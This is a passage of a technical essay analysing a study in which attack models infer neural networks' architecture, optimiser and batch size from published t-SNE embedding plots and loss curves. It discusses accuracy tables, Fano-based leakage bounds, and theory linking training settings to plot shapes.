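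This fault should not affect a ResNet18 if Grad-CAM uses its last feature maps, as it usually does. The network averages each of those maps over all its cells before producing its scores, so every cell in a map has the same weight. But each cell depends on a much larger area of the picture than the square it covers, so the pattern that caused the heat may lie some distance from that square.

A heat map shows which parts of a plot influenced the attack model's prediction, but not which features of those parts mattered. Heat on the edge of a t-SNE cluster could come from the cluster's outline, the crowding of its points or the empty space beside it. Even the location can be unclear. In their text, Zhang and colleagues give ResNet34 and ResNet50 as examples of architectures for which the attack model uses the axes of a loss plot, but the caption of the heat maps names ResNet18 and ResNet34.

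*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining classifiers of tissue images, recommends removing or adding the highlighted regions and checking whether the classifier's confidence changes. For a loss curve, this would mean erasing the first two passes and measuring how far the attack's accuracy falls. Zhang and colleagues report no such test, but they ran a comparable one on colour, retraining the attack model on SVHN t-SNE plots in full colour, in grey and in pure black and white. Its accuracy at inferring the architecture stayed at about 74%, which shows more directly than any heat map that the attack does not need colour.

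### How many bits a plot leaks

Attack accuracy measures how often one classifier is right, but a developer deciding whether to publish a plot would rather know how much any attacker could learn from it. If six architectures are equally likely, the attacker's uncertainty before seeing the plot is $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. The leakage is the average number of bits by which the plot reduces this uncertainty.

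Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the leakage from the error rate. Write $Y$ for the true architecture, $\hat{Y}$ for the attack model's guess, $e$ for the share of wrong guesses and $M$ for the number of candidates. In the form used in *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022), the uncertainty that remains after the guess satisfies

$$H(Y \mid \hat{Y}) \leq H_2(e) + e \log_2(M - 1)$$

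where $H_2(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second covers the cases where it is wrong, which leave at most $M-1$ other candidates.

The attack inferred architecture from CIFAR-10 t-SNE plots with 77.1% accuracy in the mixed setting, so $e$ is 0.229. The first term is then 0.776 bits and the second is 0.229 × log₂ 5, or 0.532 bits. At most 1.31 of the original 2.58 bits of uncertainty remain, so the guess provides at least 1.28 bits of information. This is equivalent to narrowing six equally likely architectures to about two and a half. The same calculation gives at least 1.73 bits for loss curves with axes, where accuracy was 87.1%.

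The plot contains at least as much information about the target's hyperparameters as the attack model's guess does, because the attack model has no other information about the target. The plot may contain much more. According to *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016), a minimum calculated from such guesses can be far below the true amount.

These figures apply only if the six architectures are equally likely before the attacker sees a plot. If the attacker were already 90% sure of ResNet18 and thought the other five equally likely, there would be only 0.70 bits of uncertainty for a plot to remove.

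A high attack accuracy therefore proves that a plot leaks, but a low one doesn't prove that it is safe, because the attack model may be bad at reading it. One defence that Zhang and colleagues tried sets the smaller values in each embedding to zero before drawing the t-SNE plot. On SVHN, the original attack model identified the architecture from these plots 36.5% of the time, which implies a leakage of at least 0.16 bits. After they retrained it with defended plots among its examples, its accuracy rose to 83.4%, which implies at least 1.55 bits. The defence was the same in both cases, so the plots were already leaking at least that much when the original model was tested.

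Accuracy also gives no credit for near misses. An attack that always narrows the six architectures down to the right pair and then picks one at random is right half the time, and its guesses reveal 1.58 bits. If an attack were right just as often but spread its errors evenly over the other five architectures, its guesses would reveal only 0.42 bits. The real attack's errors fall somewhere between these two patterns, since its most common confusion on CIFAR-10 t-SNE plots was between ResNet34 and ResNet50. If it were equally accurate for every architecture, its guesses at 77.1% accuracy could reveal between 1.28 and 1.81 bits, depending on how the errors were distributed.

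This range comes from a formula by Li, Guo and Hopper (2017), in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses*. They studied attackers who use the size and timing of encrypted traffic to try to identify which website someone is visiting through the anonymity network Tor. With 100 possible websites, an attack that is right only 5% of the time could reveal between 0.06 and 6.36 bits, out of a possible 6.64. Li and colleagues also measured the leakage directly and found that the WTF-PAD defence leaked an unusually large amount of information. Another team's attack on the same defence identified the website with 90% accuracy.

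## What feature embedding plots reveal

The attack on t-SNE plots beat guessing for every hyperparameter in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments. This table gives attack accuracy in per cent, with the number of candidates in brackets:

| Hyperparameter | Chance | CIFAR-10, mixed | FashionMNIST, mixed | SVHN, mixed | CIFAR-10, fixed | FashionMNIST, fixed | SVHN, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
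| Architecture family (3) | 33.3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 94.4 | 98.9 | 96.9 |
| Architecture (6) | 16.7 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Optimiser (2) | 50.0 | 96.1 | 72.9 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Batch size (4) | 25.0 | 60.5 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 77.4 | 93.6 | 74.4 |
| Batch size, shorter list (3) | 33.3 | 69.4 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 90.3 | 96.3 | 84.8 |

The mixed columns are relevant to someone who has only the plot, but the study's headline 92.8% for architecture is a fixed-setting figure. For the architecture family, the fairer baseline is again 50%.

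Knowing the other hyperparameters helped most on FashionMNIST, where it raised the accuracy of inferring the optimiser from 72.9% to 99.8% and the batch size from 52.8% to 93.6%. The plots therefore contain clear traces of both, but these traces presumably vary between kinds of network, so a pattern that identifies Adam in a ResNet18 may not identify it in a MobileNetV2.

An attacker probably couldn't get round this by inferring the architecture and batch size first, then using an attack model trained for that combination. If the errors were independent, both guesses would be right about 40% of the time (0.751 × 0.528). With 99.8% accuracy in those cases and 50% in the rest, the attacker would get the optimiser right about 70% of the time, which is slightly worse than the ordinary attack.

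### Which architectures the attack confuses

The attack identified each of the six architectures correctly at least 58% of the time on CIFAR-10. It most often confused ResNet34 and ResNet50, which is slightly surprising because a ResNet34 embedding has 512 numbers and a ResNet50 embedding has 2,048. The attack model evidently can't infer the embedding's length reliably from the plot. Zhang and colleagues note that the heat maps for these two are also hard to tell apart by eye. In the published examples, the ResNets' clusters have several sharp edges, while the MobileNets' clusters are rounder.

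Zhang and colleagues included several members of the same family, expecting them to be harder to distinguish. Their results suggest that family resemblance matters less than they expected. On SVHN, the attack identified the right architecture 74.1% of the time and the right family 81.0% of the time. If the attack model trained on the six architectures gets the family right equally often, then only 6.9 of its 25.9 percentage points of error come from confusing members of the same family. That is 27% of the errors, the same share as if its wrong answers were random. The share is 38% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on FashionMNIST, so members of the same family are somewhat harder to distinguish there, but most errors still confuse different families. This weakens the argument that the attack should extend easily to more families.

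### Small custom networks

The six standard architectures differ in many ways at once. To see whether the attack could detect smaller differences, Zhang and colleagues built their own networks for SVHN and varied eight settings. Each network had two to four convolutional layers, which look for small patterns across the image, followed by two to four fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before. A final layer then produced the ten probabilities. The other settings were:

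- the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input before passing it on (ReLU, ELU or tanh);
- the kernel size, which is the width of the patch a convolutional layer examines (3 or 5 pixels);
- max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block (on or off);
- dropout, which switches off random neurons during training (on or off);
- the batch size and the optimiser, with the same candidates as before.

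They trained each network for 30 passes through the data and again discarded the poor performers, which left 1,795 shadow models and 295 targets. The last column below shows how far the attack got from chance towards perfect accuracy, which makes settings with different numbers of candidates easier to compare.

| Setting | Candidates | Chance | Attack accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
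| Activation function | 3 | 33.3% | 92.4% | 89% |
| Fully connected layers | 3 | 33.3% | 81.9% | 73% |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 33.3% | 63.9% | 46% |
| Optimiser | 2 | 50% | 70.3% | 41% |
| Kernel size | 2 | 50% | 67.1% | 34% |
| Max-pooling | 2 | 50% | 61.8% | 24% |
| Batch size | 4 | 25% | 37.8% | 17% |
| Dropout | 2 | 50% | 54.2% | 8% |

The dropout result could easily be luck. With 295 targets, guessing has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so 54.2% is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. A weak signal would also make sense because software normally turns dropout off once training ends, so it would leave no random gaps in the embeddings. The batch size result is much less likely to be luck, at about five standard errors above chance, but the attacker still learns little because the guess is wrong 62% of the time.

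Accuracy on SVHN was far lower for the custom networks than for the standard architectures, at 70.3% rather than 97.4% for the optimiser and 37.8% rather than 57.4% for the batch size. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the plots, which they describe as almost indistinguishable to a human. But the attack model was also trained on only about one shadow model for each of the 1,728 possible combinations of the eight settings, compared with about 47 per combination in the main experiments. More shadow models might have reduced the drop.

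### Why hyperparameters change the clusters

Colour made almost no difference when the attack inferred the architecture, but it helped slightly with the batch size. Accuracy was 60.6% with full-colour plots and 57.4% with either grey or black-and-white ones. The colours mark the classes, so they show which points have landed in the wrong cluster, and this may explain the higher accuracy. Most of the information must be in the positions of the points.

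Those positions depend only on the relative distances between embeddings. If every number in every embedding tripled, the algorithm would choose widths $\sigma_i$ three times as large, and the shares $p_{j|i}$ would stay the same. A number that is identical in every embedding also has no effect, because it cancels out when the distances are computed. A hyperparameter can therefore affect a t-SNE plot only by changing which photographs the network treats as similar, and how similar.

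### Zeros in the embeddings

Zhang and colleagues suspect that feature embedding plots reveal the optimiser because it affects how many of the embedding values are zero. On CIFAR-10, 52.6% of the values were zero for networks trained with SGD, and 68.6% for networks trained with Adam. They point out that methods like t-SNE tend to be sensitive to the proportion of zeros.

If zeros fell independently, two unrelated photographs would both have non-zero values in about 22% of positions with SGD (0.474²) but only about 10% with Adam (0.314²). This smaller overlap could affect the distances between them. Real zeros don't fall independently, so these numbers are only a rough illustration of the size of the effect.

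There is independent evidence that Adam produces more zeros. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained a network with seven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and counted the dead features, those that never responded to any training image. When both optimisers reached a test error of 10.5%, about 70% of the features were dead with Adam and none with SGD. Their explanation is that Adam learns features that respond to fewer images. The network's errors rarely correct such a feature, while regularisation, a common setting, pulls its weights towards zero at every step and can eventually kill it.

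This supports the zeros explanation only indirectly. Almost no features died when Mehta and colleagues turned regularisation off, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much they used. More importantly, a dead feature puts the same zero in every embedding, so it does not affect the distances between them. The zeros that matter for a t-SNE plot come from features that respond to some photographs and not others. Mehta and colleagues also found a difference between Adam and SGD in these features. In a late layer of a lightly regularised network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, every feature learned with Adam was active at most half the time, while many learned with SGD were active more often.

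On FashionMNIST, the zero shares for ResNet18 were close, at 52.0% for SGD and 49.4% for Adam, and the small difference ran in the opposite direction from CIFAR-10. If the attack relies on zeros to identify the optimiser, it should do worse on this dataset. It did in the mixed setting, where its accuracy was 72.9%.

But in the fixed setting the attack reached 99.8%, so zeros can't be the whole cause: the plots still differed consistently between the two optimisers even though their zero shares were nearly equal. One explanation that fits both results is that a large difference in zeros between optimisers, where it exists, appears across most architectures, which would make the attack easy in the mixed setting on CIFAR-10. Without that difference, the attack would have to rely on signs of the optimiser that vary with the architecture and batch size. This explanation predicts a large difference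 in zeros on SVHN, but Zhang and colleagues don't report zero shares for that dataset.

The custom networks allow another rough check of whether zeros are the only clue to the optimiser. ReLU outputs exactly zero for any negative input, but ELU and tanh almost never output zero. If zeros were the only clue, the attack would have to guess for the two thirds of networks that use ELU or tanh, and even perfect accuracy on the rest would bring the total to only 66.7%. The measured accuracy was 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points over the ten runs. That is too close to 66.7% to settle the question, but results broken down by activation function would settle it.

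### Other effects of the optimiser

Zeros are only one way an optimiser can affect what a network learns. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have focused too much on how fast optimisers converge and too little on the different kinds of solution they find. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports one such difference, which is that SGD tends to learn simple features that are enough to fit the training data, while Adam learns a richer set. A network with richer features could easily group photographs within a class differently, although the study did not examine t-SNE plots.

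Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured embeddings more directly in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*. They trained about 3,900 networks and tracked several measures of neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training, when the embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point and these points spread out symmetrically. For a nine-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST, the measure of spread within classes ended at 0.05 with SGD and 0.04 with Adam, but at 0.20 with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding the shrinkage to the gradient.

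The similar results for SGD and Adam are consistent with the modest 72.9% on the same image collection. The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues trained for 200 passes, until the training error was almost zero, while Zhang and colleagues may have stopped well before theirs got that low. The AdamW result suggests that an attacker might find it easier to tell AdamW from Adam than Adam from SGD, but nobody has tried this on plots.

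Zhao and colleagues also compared two runs that differed only in momentum, a setting that controls how much of each step carries over into the next. The runs reached almost the same training loss but differed considerably in their measures of collapse. This matters for the attack because Zhang and colleagues tried to make their groups of models equally accurate, which evidently doesn't make the embeddings alike.

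### Activation functions and batch size

The activation function was the easiest setting to infer in the custom networks. For an input $x$, the three candidates are

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \text{ELU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & x > 0 \\ e^x - 1 & x \le 0 \end{cases}, \qquad \tanh(x) = \frac{e^x - e^{-x}}{e^x + e^{-x}}$$

ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, ELU squeezes them into the range from −1 to 0, and tanh squeezes all inputs into the range from −1 to 1. If the embedding is taken straight after the activation function, the choice of function affects the relative distances between points. Under tanh, for example, a photograph with a few extreme values can't end up far from the others.

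The activation function also affects what the network learns. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes. The tanh networks mostly kept the difference between the classes and lost the difference between the two clusters within each class. The ReLU networks also separated the classes but kept much more of the difference between clusters.

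The researchers traced this to the slope of the activation function. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it, because its slope is zero for the others. Different neurons therefore specialise in different clusters. A tanh neuron learns from all four clusters, but least from those it already responds to strongly, which pushes every neuron towards the distinction between classes. If the same holds in deeper networks, a ReLU network would keep more of the subgroups within a class, such as white trucks and red trucks, and a t-SNE plot would show them as lumps or gaps inside a cluster. Alleman and colleagues' main comparison was between ReLU and tanh, so it doesn't explain how the attack recognises ELU.

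Zhang and colleagues propose no cause for the batch size signal. One possible cause is the amount of training. Training with a batch size of 64 changes the weights nearly eight times as often per pass as training with a batch size of 512, so the embeddings may be further developed after the same number of passes. Another possible cause is the survival of rarely used features. A larger batch is more likely to contain an image that activates such a feature, so the feature gets corrected more often. Mehta and colleagues held the number of weight changes constant and found that the share of dead features under Adam fell from 70% at a batch size of 40 to 61% at 160. Both effects are gradual, which fits the attack's tendency to confuse neighbouring batch sizes.

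### The number of points and the perplexity setting

Developers can reduce the leak somewhat by plotting fewer points. When the shadow models' plots had the same density as the target's, the attack's accuracy in inferring the architecture on SVHN was 55.2% with 200 points, 68.8% with 1,000 and about 74% with 2,000. Plotting more than 2,000 points increased accuracy only slightly.

Even with 200 points, the attacker therefore scored more than three times the chance level. So few points also make a poor plot. With ten classes, there are about 20 points per class, but at the common perplexity setting of 30 the algorithm uses roughly 30 neighbours for each point. Some of these must come from other classes, so the clusters' shapes partly reflect the shortage of points.

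Changing the perplexity setting made less difference. Zhang and colleagues tried 5, 15, 30 and 80, again with matching shadow plots. Accuracy in inferring the architecture was 5.2 percentage points higher at 15 than at 5, and stayed about the same at 30 and 80. They think the plot at 5 no longer represents the embeddings properly because the algorithm considers too few neighbours. Changing perplexity within the normal range gives a developer almost no protection against an attacker who knows the setting, but a mismatch between the attacker's plots and the target's reduces the attack's accuracy much more.

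### Graph networks, transformers and UMAP

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on one other kind of model, graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. They trained these networks on CiteSeer, a collection of research papers linked by citations. The attack had to identify whether a network used GraphSAGE, GAT or GIN, three designs that combine information from linked papers in different ways. After training on only 30 shadow models, it was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

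They also started from an attack model already trained on plots of image classifiers. Given just one graph network of each design as a further example, it reached 87.1%. This suggests that some of what the attack model learns about clusters carries over to very different networks. But the experiment gets only one paragraph in an appendix, which doesn't give the number of target models or a standard deviation and covers no hyperparameter besides the design. The result shows that the attack can work outside image classification but gives little idea of how well.

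No published study appears to have tried the attack on plots from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The nearest work, *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), examined 27 models that turn text into embeddings, most of them transformers with public weights. It measured the overall shape of each model's embeddings for each of 11 text collections, including how many dimensions the embeddings effectively fill. It used a classifier to predict facts about the model from these measurements.

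It distinguished the two main transformer designs, encoders and decoders, with 98% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 72% for always guessing the more common design. However, the decoders mostly had longer embeddings, and several of the measures depend on length. Among models with 1,024-number embeddings, the only length both designs shared, accuracy was 78%, slightly below the baseline of 80%.

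The evidence for activation functions is somewhat better. The classifier picked the right function out of three 84% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common one, and did almost as well on models it had never seen. Among models with 768 numbers per embedding, it scored 86%, compared with 63% for guessing. Related models tend to use the same activation function, though, so the classifier may have recognised the model family instead. Rottach and colleagues also had the full embeddings, whereas an attacker with a t-SNE plot has only two coordinates per point. The confusion between ResNet34 and ResNet50 suggests that embedding length, their most useful clue, is hard to infer from such a plot.

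UMAP, a newer alternative to t-SNE, seems to be untested too. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) lists 45 articles that used one or the other to display what a network had learned, so the question matters in practice. UMAP also builds its plot by keeping neighbouring embeddings close together, which makes a similar leak likely, but an attacker would need to draw the shadow models' plots with UMAP and might get a different accuracy.

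The same work describes an informal test in which colleagues looked at t-SNE and UMAP plots of four networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, three with over 90% accuracy and one with about 70%. Only about half of the colleagues could pick out the less accurate network. People struggle to read even what such plots are meant to show, so a developer who sees nothing sensitive in her own plot has little reason to assume it is safe.

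## What loss curves reveal

Loss curves reveal the batch size much more reliably than t-SNE plots do. In the mixed setting, Zhang and colleagues inferred the batch size from CIFAR-10 loss curves with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 60.5% from t-SNE plots. By Fano's inequality, the guess from a loss curve contains at least 1.44 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four batch sizes, and the guess from a t-SNE plot contains at least 0.41.

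This table gives attack accuracy in per cent for loss plots with and without axes, with the number of candidates in brackets:

| Hyperparameter | Chance | CIFAR-10, axes | CIFAR-10, no axes | FashionMNIST, axes | FashionMNIST, no axes | SVHN, axes | SVHN, no axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (6) | 16.7 | 87.1 | 78.4 | 71.9 | 56.7 | 86.8 | 76.2 |
| Batch size (4) | 25.0 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
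| Optimiser (2) | 50.0 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.0 | 74.6 | 99.7 | 98.5 |

When the plots included axes, the attack scored higher on loss plots than on t-SNE plots in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was inferring architecture on FashionMNIST, where it scored 71.9% on loss plots and 75.1% on t-SNE plots.

Zhang and colleagues give 87.1% in their table of results for inferring the architecture from CIFAR-10 loss plots, but 95.3% in their introduction. The 95.3% may come from the fixed setting, because it appears beside a fixed-setting result, the 92.8% for t-SNE plots. However, they report no other fixed-setting results for loss plots.

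The optimiser was hardest to infer on FashionMNIST, from both t-SNE plots and loss curves. For t-SNE plots, one possible reason is that Adam and SGD produced similar proportions of zeros in the embeddings. Loss curves don't show embeddings, so the lower accuracy with them suggests a broader cause, perhaps that the two optimisers behave more alike on this dataset.

### What the axes add

Removing the axes lowered the attack's accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points for architecture but by less than one point for batch size. With 750 targets, an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of about one point, so the accuracy for batch size may not have changed.

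A plot without axes hides the scale of the losses but keeps the curve's shape. It therefore seems that the shape reveals the batch size and the scale partly reveals the architecture. Zhang and colleagues found that the axes helped most with ResNet34 and ResNet50, the two architectures that the attack most often misidentified without them.

Research on language models suggests a reason. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, fitted whole loss curves with the formula

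$$L = E + c_1 S^{-\alpha} + c_2 N^{-\nu} + c_3 A$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $S$ is the sum of the learning rates used so far, $A$ summarises how the learning rate has decayed so far, and the other letters are constants. The learning rate is the number by which SGD multiplies every gradient, and developers usually change it during training. For models with 50 million to a billion weights, the average error was below 2%.

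$S$ and $A$ change during training but $N$ doesn't, so the model's size raises or lowers the whole curve by a fixed amount. Nobody can see this shift in a plot without axes. The formula may not apply to ResNet34 and ResNet50, because they classify images and differ in more than size. But if it applies even roughly, it would explain why the attack needed the axes to tell them apart.

### The first two passes

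The heat maps for loss plots mostly highlighted the first two passes through the data, whether or not the plots had axes. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why batch size is visible there, but the number of weight updates is a likely reason.

When the first loss is recorded, a fifth of the way through the first pass over the training data, a network with a batch size of 64 has updated its weights about 62 times and one with a batch size of 512 about 8 times. The second network needs about 1.6 passes to reach 62 updates. If an update were equally useful at either batch size, the second network's loss curve would look like the first's stretched horizontally by a factor of eight.

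An attacker can recognise this stretch only if they know how long the run lasted. Without a horizontal axis, 10 passes at a batch size of 64 could look much like 80 passes at 512. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many passes their standard networks trained for. If the number was always the same, removing the axis didn't hide the length of training, and their results without axes would overstate how well the attack works on published plots of unknown length.

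An attacker could count the passes through the training data from some plots. Zhang and colleagues recorded the test loss once per pass, so if they joined the points with straight lines, the test curve could bend only at the end of a pass.

### A network with one weight

A simple model shows how batch size and learning rate affect a loss curve. The calculation is standard and is not part of Zhang and colleagues' study. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, whose best value is zero, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$. The curvature $h$ sets how steeply the loss rises as $w$ moves away from zero.

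The true gradient is $hw$, but SGD estimates it from $B$ photographs. The estimate has a random error $\varepsilon$ with an average of zero and a variance of $s/B$, where $s$ is the variance for a single photograph. With learning rate $r$, one step is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - r(hw_k + \varepsilon_k) = (1-rh)\,w_k - r\varepsilon_k$$

The error is unrelated to the current weight, so squaring both sides and averaging over many runs (shown by a bar) gives

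$$\overline{w_{k+1}^2} = (1-rh)^2\,\overline{w_k^2} + \frac{r^2 s}{B}$$

If $rh$ is between 0 and 2, the average squared weight settles where the two sides balance. Multiplying that value by $h/2$ gives the floor $F$ that the average loss approaches:

$$F = \frac{rs}{2B(2-rh)}$$

The average loss after $k$ steps is then

$$\overline{L_k} = F + (1-rh)^{2k}(L_0 - F)$$

The excess loss above the floor shrinks by a factor of $(1-rh)^2$ at each step. The batch size doesn't appear in that factor, but it affects the floor and determines how many steps make up a pass through the data.

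The next table sets $h$ and $s$ to 1:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Steps per 512 photographs | Excess left after 512 photographs | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 | 8 | 18.5% | 0.00041 |
| 0.1 | 512 | 1 | 81.0% | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 4 | 16.8% | 0.00043 |
| 0.8 | 512 | 1 | 4.0% | 0.00065 |

Suppose the loss starts at 0.5 and the plot's vertical axis runs from 0 to 0.5 over 300 pixels. At a learning rate of 0.1, the curves for batch sizes of 64 and 512 are 187 pixels apart after 512 photographs, but only a fifth of a pixel apart where they level off. Almost all the visible evidence of the batch size is therefore in the early part of the curve, which fits the heat maps.

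### Two settings with nearly the same curve

The attacker's task becomes much harder if the learning rate can vary too. A learning rate of 0.1 with a batch size of 64 gives nearly the same curve as 0.2 with 128. After 128 photographs, 65.6% of the excess loss remains at the first setting (two steps) and 64.0% at the second (one step).

These two curves differ most after 256 photographs, by about 0.01, or 2% of the starting loss. A developer who records the loss every 4,000 photographs would miss this gap, because by the first record both curves are at their floors, which differ by about 0.00002.

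The curves are similar because they depend mostly on the ratio of the learning rate $r$ to the batch size $B$. When $rh$ is small, the excess shrinks by a fraction of about $2rh/B$ per photograph, and the floor is about $rs/4B$. Doubling both $r$ and $B$ changes neither. The approximation fails for large steps. In the last row of the table, a learning rate of 0.8 with a batch size of 512 has the same ratio as 0.1 with 64, but the loss falls much faster at first and the floor is 58% higher.

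The jitter doesn't help distinguish the two settings either. If the gradient errors are normally distributed, the loss fluctuates around its floor with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ times the floor, so two settings with nearly equal floors also have nearly equal jitter.

A horizontal axis that counts steps would distinguish the two networks, because one takes 313 steps per pass and the other takes 157. If the axis ended at 9,390 steps and the caption mentioned 30 passes through 20,000 photographs, a reader could work out the batch size of 64 by division, without an attack model.

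### Whether the learning rate varied

The batch size result depends heavily on how Zhang and colleagues set the learning rate. They give the attack model's learning rate, 0.0001, but not those of the shadow and target models, and they don't list the learning rate among the settings they varied.

If the test used one learning rate for each optimiser, it never included a pair of runs like learning rate 0.1 with batch size 64 and learning rate 0.2 with batch size 128. The 91.4% would then be the accuracy for an attacker who trains shadow models at the target's learning rate. The attacker would have this hidden advantage even in the mixed setting, where only the architecture, optimiser and batch size are unknown.

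Developers often change the learning rate and batch size together. Wang and colleagues mention linear scaling, an established rule for SGD that raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. A developer who followed it might go from a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 64 to 0.2 and 128, two settings whose loss curves are hard to tell apart. An attacker whose shadow models all used a learning rate of 0.1 would probably infer from the developer's new curve that the batch size was still 64, and might well be confident in that wrong answer.

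An attacker could make the attack model less likely to be confidently wrong by training shadow models with many learning rates, but this couldn't restore information that the curve lacks. The calculation covers only plain SGD. Adam rescales its steps, so the combinations of learning rate and batch size that are hard to tell apart might be different for networks trained with Adam.

### Models with many weights

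The importance of the ratio isn't peculiar to a network with one weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, studied SGD on a model that learns a weighted sum of fixed features, so that the loss has many different curvatures. They measured training time $t$ by adding up the learning rates instead of counting steps. Up to constant factors, the average loss above its unavoidable minimum is

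$$N^{-ac} + (1+t)^{-a} + \int_0^t K(t-z)\left[(1+z)^{-a} + \sigma^2\right]\gamma(z)\,dz$$

The first term is the error due to the model's limited size $N$. The second is the error that would remain at time $t$ if the gradients had no noise. The integral adds up the noise from every earlier moment $z$, weighted by $K(t-z) = (1+t-z)^{-(2-1/c)}$, so older noise counts less. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe the task and the features, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the training labels.

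The batch size $B$ enters only through $\gamma = r/B$, where $r$ is the learning rate. Each step advances $t$ by $r$ and uses $B$ examples, so each example advances $t$ by $r/B$. Two runs with the same ratio should therefore have nearly the same average loss curve when plotted against the number of examples processed, even if their learning rates and batch sizes differ.

In real language models the two settings are easier to tell apart. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, derived another formula for the loss after $\tau$ steps. For a constant batch size it is

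$$L_\tau \approx E + \frac{R^2}{2\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} r_t} + \frac{Q}{2}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\frac{r_t^2}{\sum_{k=t+1}^{\tau} r_k} + r_\tau\right), \qquad Q = G^2 + \frac{X}{B}$$

$E$ is the lowest possible loss, $R$ the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, $G$ the size of the average gradient, and $X$ the variation between the gradients of individual examples. Li, Bu and Xu proved that the right-hand side is an upper limit for bowl-shaped losses. They then found it closely matched the curves of real language models after a short initial phase.

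In this formula, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the contribution from $X$ nearly unchanged per example, but roughly doubles the contribution from $G^2$. The two settings therefore look alike only when $X/B$ is much larger than $G^2$, which happens when the batch size $B$ is well below the critical batch size, $X/G^2$.

Li, Bu and Xu also compared lowering the learning rate with raising the batch size, in runs that kept the same ratio of the two throughout and trained on the same amount of text. Lowering the learning rate gave a validation loss 0.017 to 0.743 lower. On an axis 300 pixels tall that covers 2.5 units of loss, the gap would be 2 to 89 pixels, so an attacker could often see it.

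That doesn't contradict the calculation for plain SGD, because Li, Bu and Xu's experiments used Muon and AdamW, which do more to the gradient than multiply it by the learning rate.

### Why a formula cannot replace the shadow models

An attacker who knows neither $G$ nor $X$ can't calculate a constant batch size $B$ by fitting this formula to a published loss curve. Li, Bu and Xu point out that when the batch size is constant, a fit cannot separate $G$ from $X$, because the curve depends only on their combination $Q$.

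A fit also can't recover how large the learning rate was, only how it changed during the run. If every learning rate and $R^2$ were ten times as large, and $Q$ a tenth as large, the formula would give exactly the same curve.

An attacker can estimate the missing constants by training shadow models on similar data with known learning rates and batch sizes. Their loss curves indicate the likely values of $R$, $G$ and $X$ for the target. These constants presumably also depend on the architecture and the optimiser, so the attacker needs many kinds of shadow model.

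### Steps or examples on the horizontal axis

Whether a loss curve reveals the batch size can depend on its horizontal axis. Far above the critical batch size, $X/B$ is tiny and $Q$ is close to $G^2$, so increasing the batch size further barely changes a plot of loss against steps.

Wang and colleagues observed this in language models trained with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. The three loss curves were nearly identical when plotted against steps, with losses differing by a standard deviation of about 0.008, or roughly one pixel on the axis just described. They were clearly separate when plotted against tokens, because the run with the largest batches took a quarter as many steps as the run with the smallest to process the same amount of text.

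The horizontal axis in Zhang and colleagues' plots counts fifths of a pass through the training data, which is equivalent to counting examples. This favours the attacker when batches are large and the learning rate is fixed. Published plots often count steps instead. The attack might do considerably worse on those plots if neither the axis nor the caption relates steps to the amount of data, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

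### The drop when the learning rate decays

Readers can sometimes recognise the schedule, meaning how the learning rate changes during training, from a loss curve without using an attack model. Many language model developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate briefly, holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it sharply.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained a language model with 150 million weights on a schedule that decays the learning rate near the end of the run. The loss fell much faster during the decay than during the rest of training, and a decay lasting between 5% and 10% of the run worked best in their experiments. A sudden drop near the end of a published curve would therefore suggest both the kind of schedule and when the decay began.

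The drop occurs because the learning rate limits how low the loss can settle. In the one-weight network, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 64, the loss settles at 0.00041 and training looks finished. If the developer then cuts the learning rate to 0.01, the floor falls to 0.00004 and the loss drops towards it.

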